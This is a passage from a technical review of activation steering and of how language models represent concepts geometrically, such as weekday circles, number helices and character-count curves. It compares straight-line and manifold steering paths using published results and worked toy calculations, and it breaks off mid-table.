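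A single word may also cover more than one concept. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of computing steering vectors in four open models. They applied the same vectors at the same strength while the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported about their risk-taking and what they did. A vector built from questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor way to make a model act more cautiously.

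*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) departs furthest from assumption (a) by giving each sample its own axis. In its model, steering works only if the vector points partly along that axis and partly at right angles to it, so even a vector perfectly aligned with the axis has no effect. But the formula assumes that the two contributions multiply, so deriving it isn't evidence that they do.

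### When more stops meaning more

Using a fixed vector with adjustable strength assumes that the model's states remain usable across the whole range of strengths. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested a range of strengths for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. At a strength of α = 0.3, on prompts that didn't involve the concepts, the vectors moved 48 of 53 concepts in the intended direction in the 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in the 7-billion-parameter model. From α = 1.3 on, the measure of the concept no longer moved in the steering direction.

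*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a similar pattern when switching models from English to Chinese. Like Raj, it measures steering strength relative to the length of the activation. Many settings with a modest relative strength worked, while larger values more often came with unstable or degenerate text. This is consistent with the steered activation leaving the usable region once it moves far enough along the vector. But a very strong push also outweighs the prompt's contribution to the activation, which could damage the text by itself.

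A rising score can also mislead because the vector may be promoting a particular word. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this by keeping the task the same but changing what the output labels mean. Unsteered models followed the new meanings. The effect of steering did not reverse to match them, and part of it remained tied to the same literal label. Increasing α produced more of that label, whether or not it was still the right answer.

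### One vector, four tasks

Bigelow and colleagues show that a model can respond to steering almost exactly as a linear theory predicts, but Hewitt shows that this isn't guaranteed. Hewitt tested Olah's tenets directly in two experiments, using gradient descent to train vectors for common language models and ordinary steering goals.

In one experiment, a single vector steers for four different tasks, but only one at any given coefficient. One of the tasks is to write responses that another language model judges to be negative in sentiment. Raising the coefficient switches the model from one behaviour to another, whereas it should strengthen a single behaviour if a longer vector means more of the same feature.

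In the other experiment, two vectors each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward a third task unrelated to either. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum should have produced both original behaviours together.

A very small network is enough to show how this can happen. Many neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts of two vectors that we add, and let three neurons compute max(0, s₁ − s₂), max(0, s₂ − s₁) and max(0, s₁ + s₂ − 1). Their outputs are:

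| Added | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second vector only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both vectors | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each neuron triggers its own behaviour, the sum of the two vectors triggers only the third behaviour. Neurons can also combine to respond to only one band of coefficients. For example, max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3) equals 1 at α = 2, and 0 whenever α is below 1 or above 3. Several such bands side by side would make one direction trigger several behaviours, depending on the coefficient. A transformer layer contains thousands of neurons, and gradient descent can adjust every number in the vector to use them.

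Some argue that this freedom makes trained vectors unnatural, unlike averages. Hewitt rejects that distinction and also doubts that difference-in-means steering produces natural activations.

The objection is fair if the question is how models represent concepts in ordinary use. Olah's tenets are about features, and a direction that steers toward negative sentiment at one strength may not be the model's feature for negative sentiment. Hewitt's experiments therefore don't settle whether the features a model uses obey the tenets. The experiments are stronger evidence against steering as a method, because steering relies on how the later layers respond to the added vector.

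Vectors computed from averages also show milder versions of both failures. Some of the mathematical vectors above came from contrasting a concept with a single collection of general mathematics. At α = 1.3, 94% of the words the model wrote with these vectors were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Random vectors didn't do this, so the long vector had a specific effect other than the intended concept. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) found that merging the vectors for several behaviours into one was largely unsuccessful. Neither result comes close to four clean behaviours from one vector. The most direct test of the objection would be to repeat Hewitt's experiments with ordinary differences of means.

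The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that each make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. This is compatible with a single code direction r, because in a linear score r · h, r can point slightly along each of them. If 800 such vectors of equal length have equal effects, though, each can have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√800, or 0.035, with r. Each would then have to be at least 28 times as long as a vector along r to have the same effect. The number of vectors therefore can't show whether there is a single code direction without a comparison of their strengths.

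Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments refute the stronger claim that we can assume linearity for any vector that steers well. A vector that makes a model negative at α = 2 could do something else at α = 4, and two vectors that work separately could fail when combined. Bigelow and colleagues' predictions still hold for the personas, models and coefficients they tested, because they measured the response in those cases.

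## What shapes do concepts take inside language models?

To study how a model arranges a concept in ordinary use, researchers record the activations for each value of the concept, such as each day of the week, and usually plot them along the first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Many researchers also edit the activations and check whether the output changes as expected from the shape in the plot, because the model may not use that shape.

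### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalizes using several vectors at once, so a concept that fills a plane should need many similar ones. They therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and plotted what each group rebuilt.

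Three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 formed circles, with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around them. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first tracks intensity, which sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, along with 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The position on the circle therefore carries most of the information the model uses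 to tell which day the prompt names. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so having a circle isn't enough to do the task.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts that to February. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the result into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

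The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of days or months at that token before layers 22 to 25. The two sets of results are compatible because later layers can get the month from the circle at the word "August", even if they do the addition without using that circle.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and split them into waves with a Fourier transform. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in a roughly straight line. They combined the two patterns, adding a wave with period 100:

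h(a) ≈ ua + Σ_T [c_T cos(2πa/T) + s_T sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the activation for the number a, and u, c_T and s_T are fixed vectors. The line and any one of the circles together make a helix. On the period-10 circle, 27 is seven tenths of the way round, in the same place as 7, 17 and 37. These numbers have different positions on the line and on the period-100 circle.

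To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial with nine terms:

| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
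|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of what the model needs for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on the other three tasks, so the activations probably contain structure that the formula leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which is evidence that the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

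### Counting characters

To predict text with a fixed line width, a model has to determine when to start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the text has used 42 of the line's 50 characters, so "tin" still fits but "aluminum" does not.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. To change the model's internal count, they subtracted the average for the true count from the activation and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the part of the activation within those six dimensions. Removing the six dimensions did little harm except where the next token was a line break.

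The edit is the same operation as difference-in-means steering, and it worked even though the counts lie on a curve. But the researchers computed a separate average for each target count instead of scaling one vector to reach all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model puts the counts on a curve instead of a straight line. First, to keep 150 values a noticeable distance apart on a line, the model would need very long activations for the highest counts, and layer normalization would undo much of the difference in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart at similar lengths. Second, attention heads can rotate a curve. Some heads rotate the curve for the character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, a head could only multiply the two, and the product would grow steadily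 with no natural threshold.

### Grids learned from the prompt

Days and numbers have the same order in nearly every text, but a model can also learn a shape from a single prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. (This is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who worked on the causal inner product.) The prompt never showed the grid; it only listed the words in the order a random walk between neighbours visited them. When the walk was long enough, Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for the words formed the grid in their first two principal components.

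When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. One set of activations can therefore contain two shapes for the same words.

Park and colleagues also moved a word's activation to another word's place on the grid by changing only its leading components. The model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position in 57% of cases when they changed two components and 68% when they changed three, compared with 17% when they changed none. They conclude that the components have some causal effect on the predictions but don't fully explain them.

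*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) gives a simpler explanation of the grid. Some attention heads copy information about the previous word into the current word's activation. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes mixed with those of its neighbours. One round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a clear grid.

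The same experiments also switched off 32 heads of another kind, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid stayed intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads damaged both accuracy and the grid. So the model can have the grid and still do the task badly. The mixing account also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many steps, since the previous-word heads are active from the start.

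*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use the grid in another task. After the random walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. Open models reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so failure to learn the rule can't be the whole problem. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert". The evidence that models compute with the shape is weaker for the grid than for the other three.

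### Why the points lie on curves

According to Wurgaft and colleagues, two 2026 papers, by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues, show that the statistics of the training text reflect the similarities between days and shape the activations. Modell and colleagues developed a formal account in 2025 of how the geometry of activations relates to a concept's structure. For a cycle, a short calculation shows why similarity leads to a circle.

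Suppose the similarity k(d) between two days of the week depends only on d, the number of days between them. It is 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Suppose also that the dot product of the model's activations for any two days equals their similarity. The similarities form a 7 × 7 matrix, and its eigenvectors, the lists of seven numbers that the matrix only rescales, give the principal components.

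Number the days j = 0 to 6, and take a wave cos(θj) that completes m cycles per week, so that θ = 2πm/7. Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives, for day j,

Σ_d k(d) cos(θ(j + d)) = cos(θj) Σ_d k(d) cos(θd) − sin(θj) Σ_d k(d) sin(θd)

where d runs from −3 to 3. The last sum is zero, because k(d) is the same for d and −d while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times a constant:

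λ_m = Σ_d k(d) cos(2πmd/7)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the same steps work for sin(θj). The constants are 3.00 for m = 0, 1.43 for m = 1, 0.32 for m = 2 and 0.25 for m = 3. The wave with m = 0 is the same for every day, so subtracting the mean removes it. The sine and cosine with m = 1 then account for 72% of the remaining variance. Plotting one against the other puts day j at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

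which gives seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The faster waves add smaller coordinates in other dimensions, so the complete set of points lies on a closed curve that bends out of the plane.

If the similarity of two numbers depended only on their last digits, the same argument would give waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Three of these are in the number helix, but the argument alone doesn't explain why those three are strong.

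Letters and ages don't wrap around, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that the activations for them lie on open curves. The two smoothest waves on an open sequence complete about half a cycle and one full cycle over its length. Plotting these waves, cos u and cos 2u, against each other gives an arch, because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1. Park and colleagues prove a related result for the grids. If a model keeps the activations of neighbouring words as close together as possible without letting all the activations collapse into one, the first two principal components are the smoothest non-constant waves on the graph. Plotting these components against each other reproduces the shape of the graph, whether it is a ring or a grid.

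The character counts fit this picture, but their curve also ripples. Gurnee and colleagues began with 150 points on a circle, each similar only to its near neighbours. Reproducing those similarities exactly takes many wave components. When they kept only the five strongest, the circle became a rippled curve, and the similarity between points fell below zero with distance before rising again. Haiku's character counts show the same pattern.

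### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The calculation gives positions only for the seven days of the week, so a smooth curve drawn through them is a guess about the points in between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that the shifts represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When the researchers moved the day's activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than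 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't put activations in the gap between them either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre. When the prompt favoured neither day, the distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. This fits Olah's tenet that the length of a feature's vector reflects confidence.

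In ordinary web text, the activations for a given day of the week are widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 excerpts that end in a day and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved all seven activations together, and subtracting each excerpt's average left seven separate clusters. This supports steering with a fixed vector, because if context shifts Tuesday and Friday by about the same amount, the difference between them stays about the same from one text to the next.

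Days of the week are separate words with nothing in between, so they may be unusually likely to form clusters. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### A circle still fits in a plane

These shapes are compatible with linear subspaces, but they rule out the idea that every concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear "in the sense that they are contained in a low-dimensional linear subspace", and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. When a feature lies on a curved manifold, Gurnee and colleagues define it as "the set of all scalings of that manifold, contracting to the origin", so a circle of days of the week becomes a cone.

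A successful linear probe is poor evidence that a concept lies on a straight line, because linear probes can also work on circles and other curves. A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a fixed vector. On the circle calculated above, the dot products with Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. In Haiku, a single linear formula predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie on a curve in six dimensions.

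The direction that separates nearby values can also change along the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, linear classifiers identified which of nine possible means a number sequence had, with 87% to 99% accuracy depending on the layer. But a direction that separated sequences with a mean of 300 from those with a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve.

Knowing that a concept lies in a linear subspace guarantees less for steering than knowing that it lies along a single direction. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we want a vector that moves each day three days later. Thursday minus Monday takes Monday exactly to Thursday. Adding the same vector to Tuesday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, whose angle is closest to Thursday's instead of Friday's. A rotation would work for every day. Rotation is also linear, but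 it multiplies the activation by a matrix, and adding a fixed vector can't have the same effect on every day.

### Sentiment, honesty and persona

Days, numbers, character counts and grid positions all have known values, so researchers could label each activation and see where it fell. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to parametrize. None of the experiments above measures the shape of sentiment, honesty or persona, the usual targets of steering. Engels and colleagues searched without labels but found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

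Researchers can't tell from the data they usually collect for steering whether a model represents a concept along a straight line or a curve, because examples with and without a property give only two averages, and two points always lie on a straight line. Detecting a curve takes at least three levels of the property, such as negative, neutral and positive reviews. Even then, if the neutral average is far from the line between the other two, the model may represent sentiment along a curve, or neutral reviews may differ in some other way, such as being shorter.

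The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues come closest to measuring the shape of an abstract trait. But they test how adding a vector changes the model's output, so the model's natural activations for a persona could still lie on a curve.

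## What happens along the straight line between two activations?

Researchers put points from the straight line between two activations into the model and read its output. The days of the week suit this experiment because they have a known order, so it's easy to check whether the output passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the line from Monday to Thursday.

### Blurring and jumping in a toy model

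A toy model has seven weekday centroids of length 1. It scores each day by taking the dot product of the activation with that day's centroid and multiplying by 10, and softmax turns the seven scores into probabilities. What does the model predict halfway between the Monday and Thursday centroids?

The answer depends on how the centroids are arranged. Suppose first that they are evenly spaced around a flat circle. The midpoint then lies deep inside the circle, with a length of only 0.22. Now suppose instead that the dot product of two centroids is 1 for a day and itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. Vectors in a plane can't have these similarities, but vectors in more dimensions can. The two arrangements give very different predictions at the midpoint:

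| Day | Flat circle | Similarities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9% | 38% |
| Tuesday | 40% | 8% |
| Wednesday | 40% | 8% |
| Thursday | 9% | 38% |
| Friday to Sunday, each | 1% | 2–3% |

On the flat circle, moving along the straight line spreads probability over the right days. Following the circle instead would give Tuesday and Wednesday 50% each, which isn't very different. In the second arrangement, probability jumps from Monday to Thursday, skipping Tuesday and Wednesday.

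A short calculation shows when this happens. Write k(i) for the similarity of two days that are i days apart, and let the endpoints be d days apart. At the midpoint, the dot product with either endpoint is [k(0) + k(d)]/2. For the day next to an endpoint, it is [k(1) + k(d − 1)]/2. The endpoints therefore beat the neighbouring day when

k(0) + k(d) > k(1) + k(d − 1)

which is the same as

k(0) − k(1) > k(d − 1) − k(d)

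The prediction skips the neighbouring day if similarity falls more over the first day of separation than over the last. In the second arrangement the two drops are 0.5 and 0.2, so the prediction skips it. On the flat circle they are 0.38 and 0.68, and the condition doesn't hold for any pair of days. As long as similarity keeps falling with distance, a neighbouring day that isn't the top prediction at the midpoint isn't the top prediction anywhere else on the line.

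A plot of the centroids may not show which case applies. In the second arrangement, the first two principal components account for two thirds of the variance, and plotting them shows seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The jump comes from the other dimensions, which the plot leaves out.

The toy example can also show why a model might stop naming days. If we add an eighth output with a fixed score of 4 to represent all words that aren't days, it gets 0.2% of the probability at Monday's centroid on the flat circle. At the midpoint it gets 74%, because the activation is short and every day gets a low score. In the second arrangement, where the midpoint has a length of 0.71, it gets only 12% there.

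### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of questions that ask the model to count forward from a weekday, a month, a letter or a person's age. They took all activations from the last token of the prompt at layer 28 of 32 and grouped them by the correct answer, so the activations for "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the centroid for Wednesday.

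They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through every centroid. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. This curve is their activation manifold, and *manifold steering* means moving along it.

A second curve describes the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, each output becomes a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The researchers averaged these lists by correct answer, took the square root of every entry, and fitted a spline through the results. The square roots make distances easy to compute. Since the probabilities sum to one, the roots form a vector of length 1, and the distance between two such vectors gives the *Hellinger distance* between the distributions p and q:

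d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The resulting curve is the behaviour manifold. It is also a loop for weekdays, because the model gives the days next to its answer more probability than distant ones.

Before steering anything, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether distances between activations match distances along the behaviour manifold. These are the correlations:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
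|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this agreement follows from the order of the labels alone. The distance along an open curve from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of the steps between them, so it grows with the age gap on any curve that passes through the ages in order. The near-perfect values for letters and ages therefore mainly show that neither curve has very uneven steps. The low values for straight-line distance are more informative, because they mean that two ages can be far apart in the model's outputs without being correspondingly far apart in activation space.

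### Steering along the line and along the curve

In the main experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path for up to 50 pairs of centroids per task. They put 50 points from each path into the model and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

Probability moved steadily through the values in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, tokens that aren't days sometimes got more probability in total than any single day.

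To measure how natural the outputs were, they used the overlap between two distributions, Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The negative logarithm of the overlap is the *Bhattacharyya distance*. At each of the 50 points, they took this distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, then added up the results. They call the total the *energy* of the path:

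| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line had 2.8 times the energy of the curve on average, and the difference was statistically significant in all four tasks.

Although the ratios are similar, the straight line takes the model's outputs much further from natural ones for ages than for weekdays. The energy is a sum over 50 points, so 0.93 for weekdays is about 0.019 per point, which corresponds to a 98% overlap with the nearest natural output. Even if the middle ten points accounted for the whole 0.93, the overlap there would still be about 91%. For ages, the average overlap is about 76% along the straight line, compared with 90% along the curve.

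The probability of tokens other than days should also be compared with its value without steering. Goodfire describes the straight path as producing predictions that "aren't even days of the week". But Gupta and colleagues found that on these same questions, the seven days together get only 74% of the probability without any steering. If steering spread that 74% evenly over three or more days, each would get less than 25%, and the other tokens' combined 26% would exceed any single day without having increased.

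The good results along the curve also follow partly from how it was constructed. The spline from Tuesday to Friday passes exactly through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday. If replacing an activation with the Wednesday centroid makes the model answer "Wednesday", any path through that centroid will produce "Wednesday" there, including a chain of three straight lines from each day to the next. The experiment is good evidence that a path should go through the intermediate values, but it doesn't show that the path has to be smooth or curved between them.

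### Working backwards from the outputs

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They started with a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would make the model produce the outputs along it. If the natural activations have a special role, the search should recover them.

The search adjusted a flexible path with ten control points, starting from the straight line between the centroids. At 20 points along the path, it compared the model's outputs with the target distributions, averaged over 16 prompts, and changed the path to reduce the difference. Wurgaft and colleagues call the result the *pullback* path. They measured how closely it followed the activation manifold with an R² score, where 1 is a perfect match:

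| Task | Pullback path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is stronger evidence than the forward test in one respect, because the search did not use the positions of the intermediate centroids. It started on the straight line and moved most of the way to the curve in three of the four tasks.

Two restrictions helped the search. It could change only the first 32 principal components of natural activations, so it couldn't use most of the directions in activation space. For months, letters and ages, a penalty also kept the activation's length close to the lengths at the two ends. This penalty was meant to keep the search away from a "high-norm shortcut", which suggests that unnaturally long activations can produce the same outputs. The weekday search had no such penalty and still scored 0.77.

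The R² score is also limited because it compares the paths only in the directions that account for 99% of the variation along the manifold path. A pullback path could match the curve well in those directions while moving away from natural activations in others. So the result shows that the curve is a solution the search tends to find under these restrictions, but not that the model needs activations on the curve to produce these outputs.

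### Three ways to measure the length of a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest paths, each under a different metric. A metric here is a matrix G(h) for every activation h, which sets the cost of a small step from h in each direction. If a path π(t) runs from h₀ to h₁ as t goes from 0 to 1, and π̇(t) is its velocity, its length is

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t) ) dt

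The *flat metric* sets G to the identity matrix everywhere, so a step costs the same in every place and direction. The length is then the ordinary one, and

∫₀¹ ‖π̇(t)‖ dt ≥ ‖∫₀¹ π̇(t) dt‖ = ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The two sides are equal only if the velocity never changes direction, so the shortest path is the straight line. Linear steering therefore corresponds to assuming that all of activation space is equally easy to cross.

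The *density metric* makes steps cheap where natural activations are common:

G(h) = I / (αρ(h) + β)

Here ρ(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations at h, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are positive constants that set how much the density matters. Suppose that in the flat weekday toy example, distance counts once on the circle and double elsewhere. The length of the straight line from Monday to Thursday then rises from 1.95 to 3.90. The arc's length stays at 2.69, so the arc becomes the shortest path.

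The ratio of the arc's length to the straight line's is 1.38 for Monday and Thursday but only 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday, so the choice of path hardly matters between neighbouring days. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which uses curved paths to steer between personas, also notes that curved and straight steering are equivalent when this ratio is about 1.

The *pullback metric* measures a step by how much it changes the output:

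G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

The matrix J(h) gives the rate at which each output probability changes with each number in the activation, g measures distances between outputs, and ε is a small positive constant. A step that leaves the output unchanged counts as almost no distance, however far it moves the activation. For weekdays, the eight output probabilities sum to one, so they can change in at most seven independent ways. For any one prompt, steps in at least 4,089 of the 4,096 independent directions at each point therefore count as almost no distance.

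Under the proposal, the last two metrics lead to roughly the same paths. This clearly explains what linear steering leaves out, but the experiments test it only indirectly, because the curved paths come from the spline, not from a measured density. If natural activations form seven clusters with little between them, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays, a metric based on measured density would also lengthen paths through the gaps. The shortest path might still go from cluster to cluster, but nothing would make it curve between them.

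### Grids, and a car in a valley

Days, months, letters and ages each have a single order. To test two-dimensional shapes, Wurgaft and colleagues returned to the task in which a model learns a grid from a random walk over unrelated words. They used a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder, with walks of 2,048 words, and fitted a smooth surface instead of a curve through the centroids.

Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances in the outputs for both shapes. Straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row while the column stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other changed the column while the row stayed nearly the same. Straight lines again produced jumps. These averages come from only five prompts.

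Weekdays can have a second dimension too. The researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B for weekdays up to 20 days ahead, which made the model less certain. The centroids for each range of numbers formed a separate circle, and the circles together formed a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles kept the days in order, but the model was less certain on the circles for larger numbers. Activations for less certain answers can therefore naturally lie away from the main circle.

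The last test used the small network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Its activations for different positions form a curve that nearly closes, because the network gives similar activations to the wall at one end and the goal at the other. Straight-line distance between activations was therefore almost unrelated to distance along the behaviour manifold (correlation 0.06), while distance along the activation curve closely matched it (0.99). On a straight path between the activations for two positions, the decoded images showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

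The images are the best evidence here. For the numerical comparisons, the researchers defined the "output" as a probability for each position, computed from the distance between the activation and that position's centroid. An activation far from every centroid gets a spread-out distribution by definition. The close match between activations and outputs, and the success of the reverse search in this model, therefore partly reflect this definition.

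### Halfway between 300 and 700

Unlike weekdays, numbers have clear intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Llama 3.2 1B reads a long list of random numbers and predicts the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely match the distribution that generated the list. The activations for lists with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700 form a curve.

The steering experiment moves the activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700. This should shift the predicted mean to 500 and leave the standard deviation at 100. Linear steering reaches a mean of 500, but the predicted distribution becomes much wider. Steering along a spline through the centroids shifts the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

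A straight line doesn't have to cause this widening. The steering takes place at the last layer, where only layer normalization and one matrix multiplication remain. If we ignore the normalization, the halfway activation gives each number y the average of its two log-probabilities. For two exact normal distributions, that average is, apart from constants,

−[(y − 300)² + (y − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(y − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

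This describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which is exactly the target. The jump condition from the weekday toy example leads to the same conclusion, because a squared distance grows slowly at first and quickly later.

The result changes if the distributions have heavier tails. Suppose each is 95% normal and 5% spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999. Each has a standard deviation of about 125, but averaging their log-probabilities gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 225. A little probability far from the mean can therefore widen the result a lot. This may be what happens in Llama, although layer normalization could also contribute.

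The model also makes wide predictions without steering. In another experiment from *The Shape of Beliefs*, the list switches from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adapts quickly, but its predictions first become wider and take about 300 tokens to narrow again. Linear steering was meant to change only the mean, and it clearly fails to do that, but the steered activation may resemble the natural state of a model that is unsure of the mean.

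Steering along the difference between the classifier weight vectors for 700 and 300, instead of the difference between centroids, also widened the predictions. A direction that changed gradually with the target mean did better, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Did the two paths differ only in shape?

A fair comparison of a straight and a curved path should keep everything else the same, including the endpoints. In the weekday experiment, both paths run from one centroid to another, but the two interventions can put different activations into the model even at the endpoints. According to the appendix by Wurgaft and colleagues, the linear intervention replaces the whole activation, while the manifold intervention replaces only its 64 principal components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation.

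The part of the activations outside the 64 components probably matters little for weekdays and letters. Those tasks have only 49 and 48 prompts, so the differences among their activations fit within 64 dimensions. If the components come from these prompts alone, they capture everything that varies between prompts, and the two interventions agree at the endpoints. The ages task has 909 prompts, so the part left out could be substantial. But the ratio between the two energies is about the same there as in the other tasks, which suggests that this part isn't the main cause of the gap.

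*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, whose main subject is a learned path, includes a more even comparison. It limits both the straight line and the spline to the same 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The gap almost disappears:

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Target is the top prediction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
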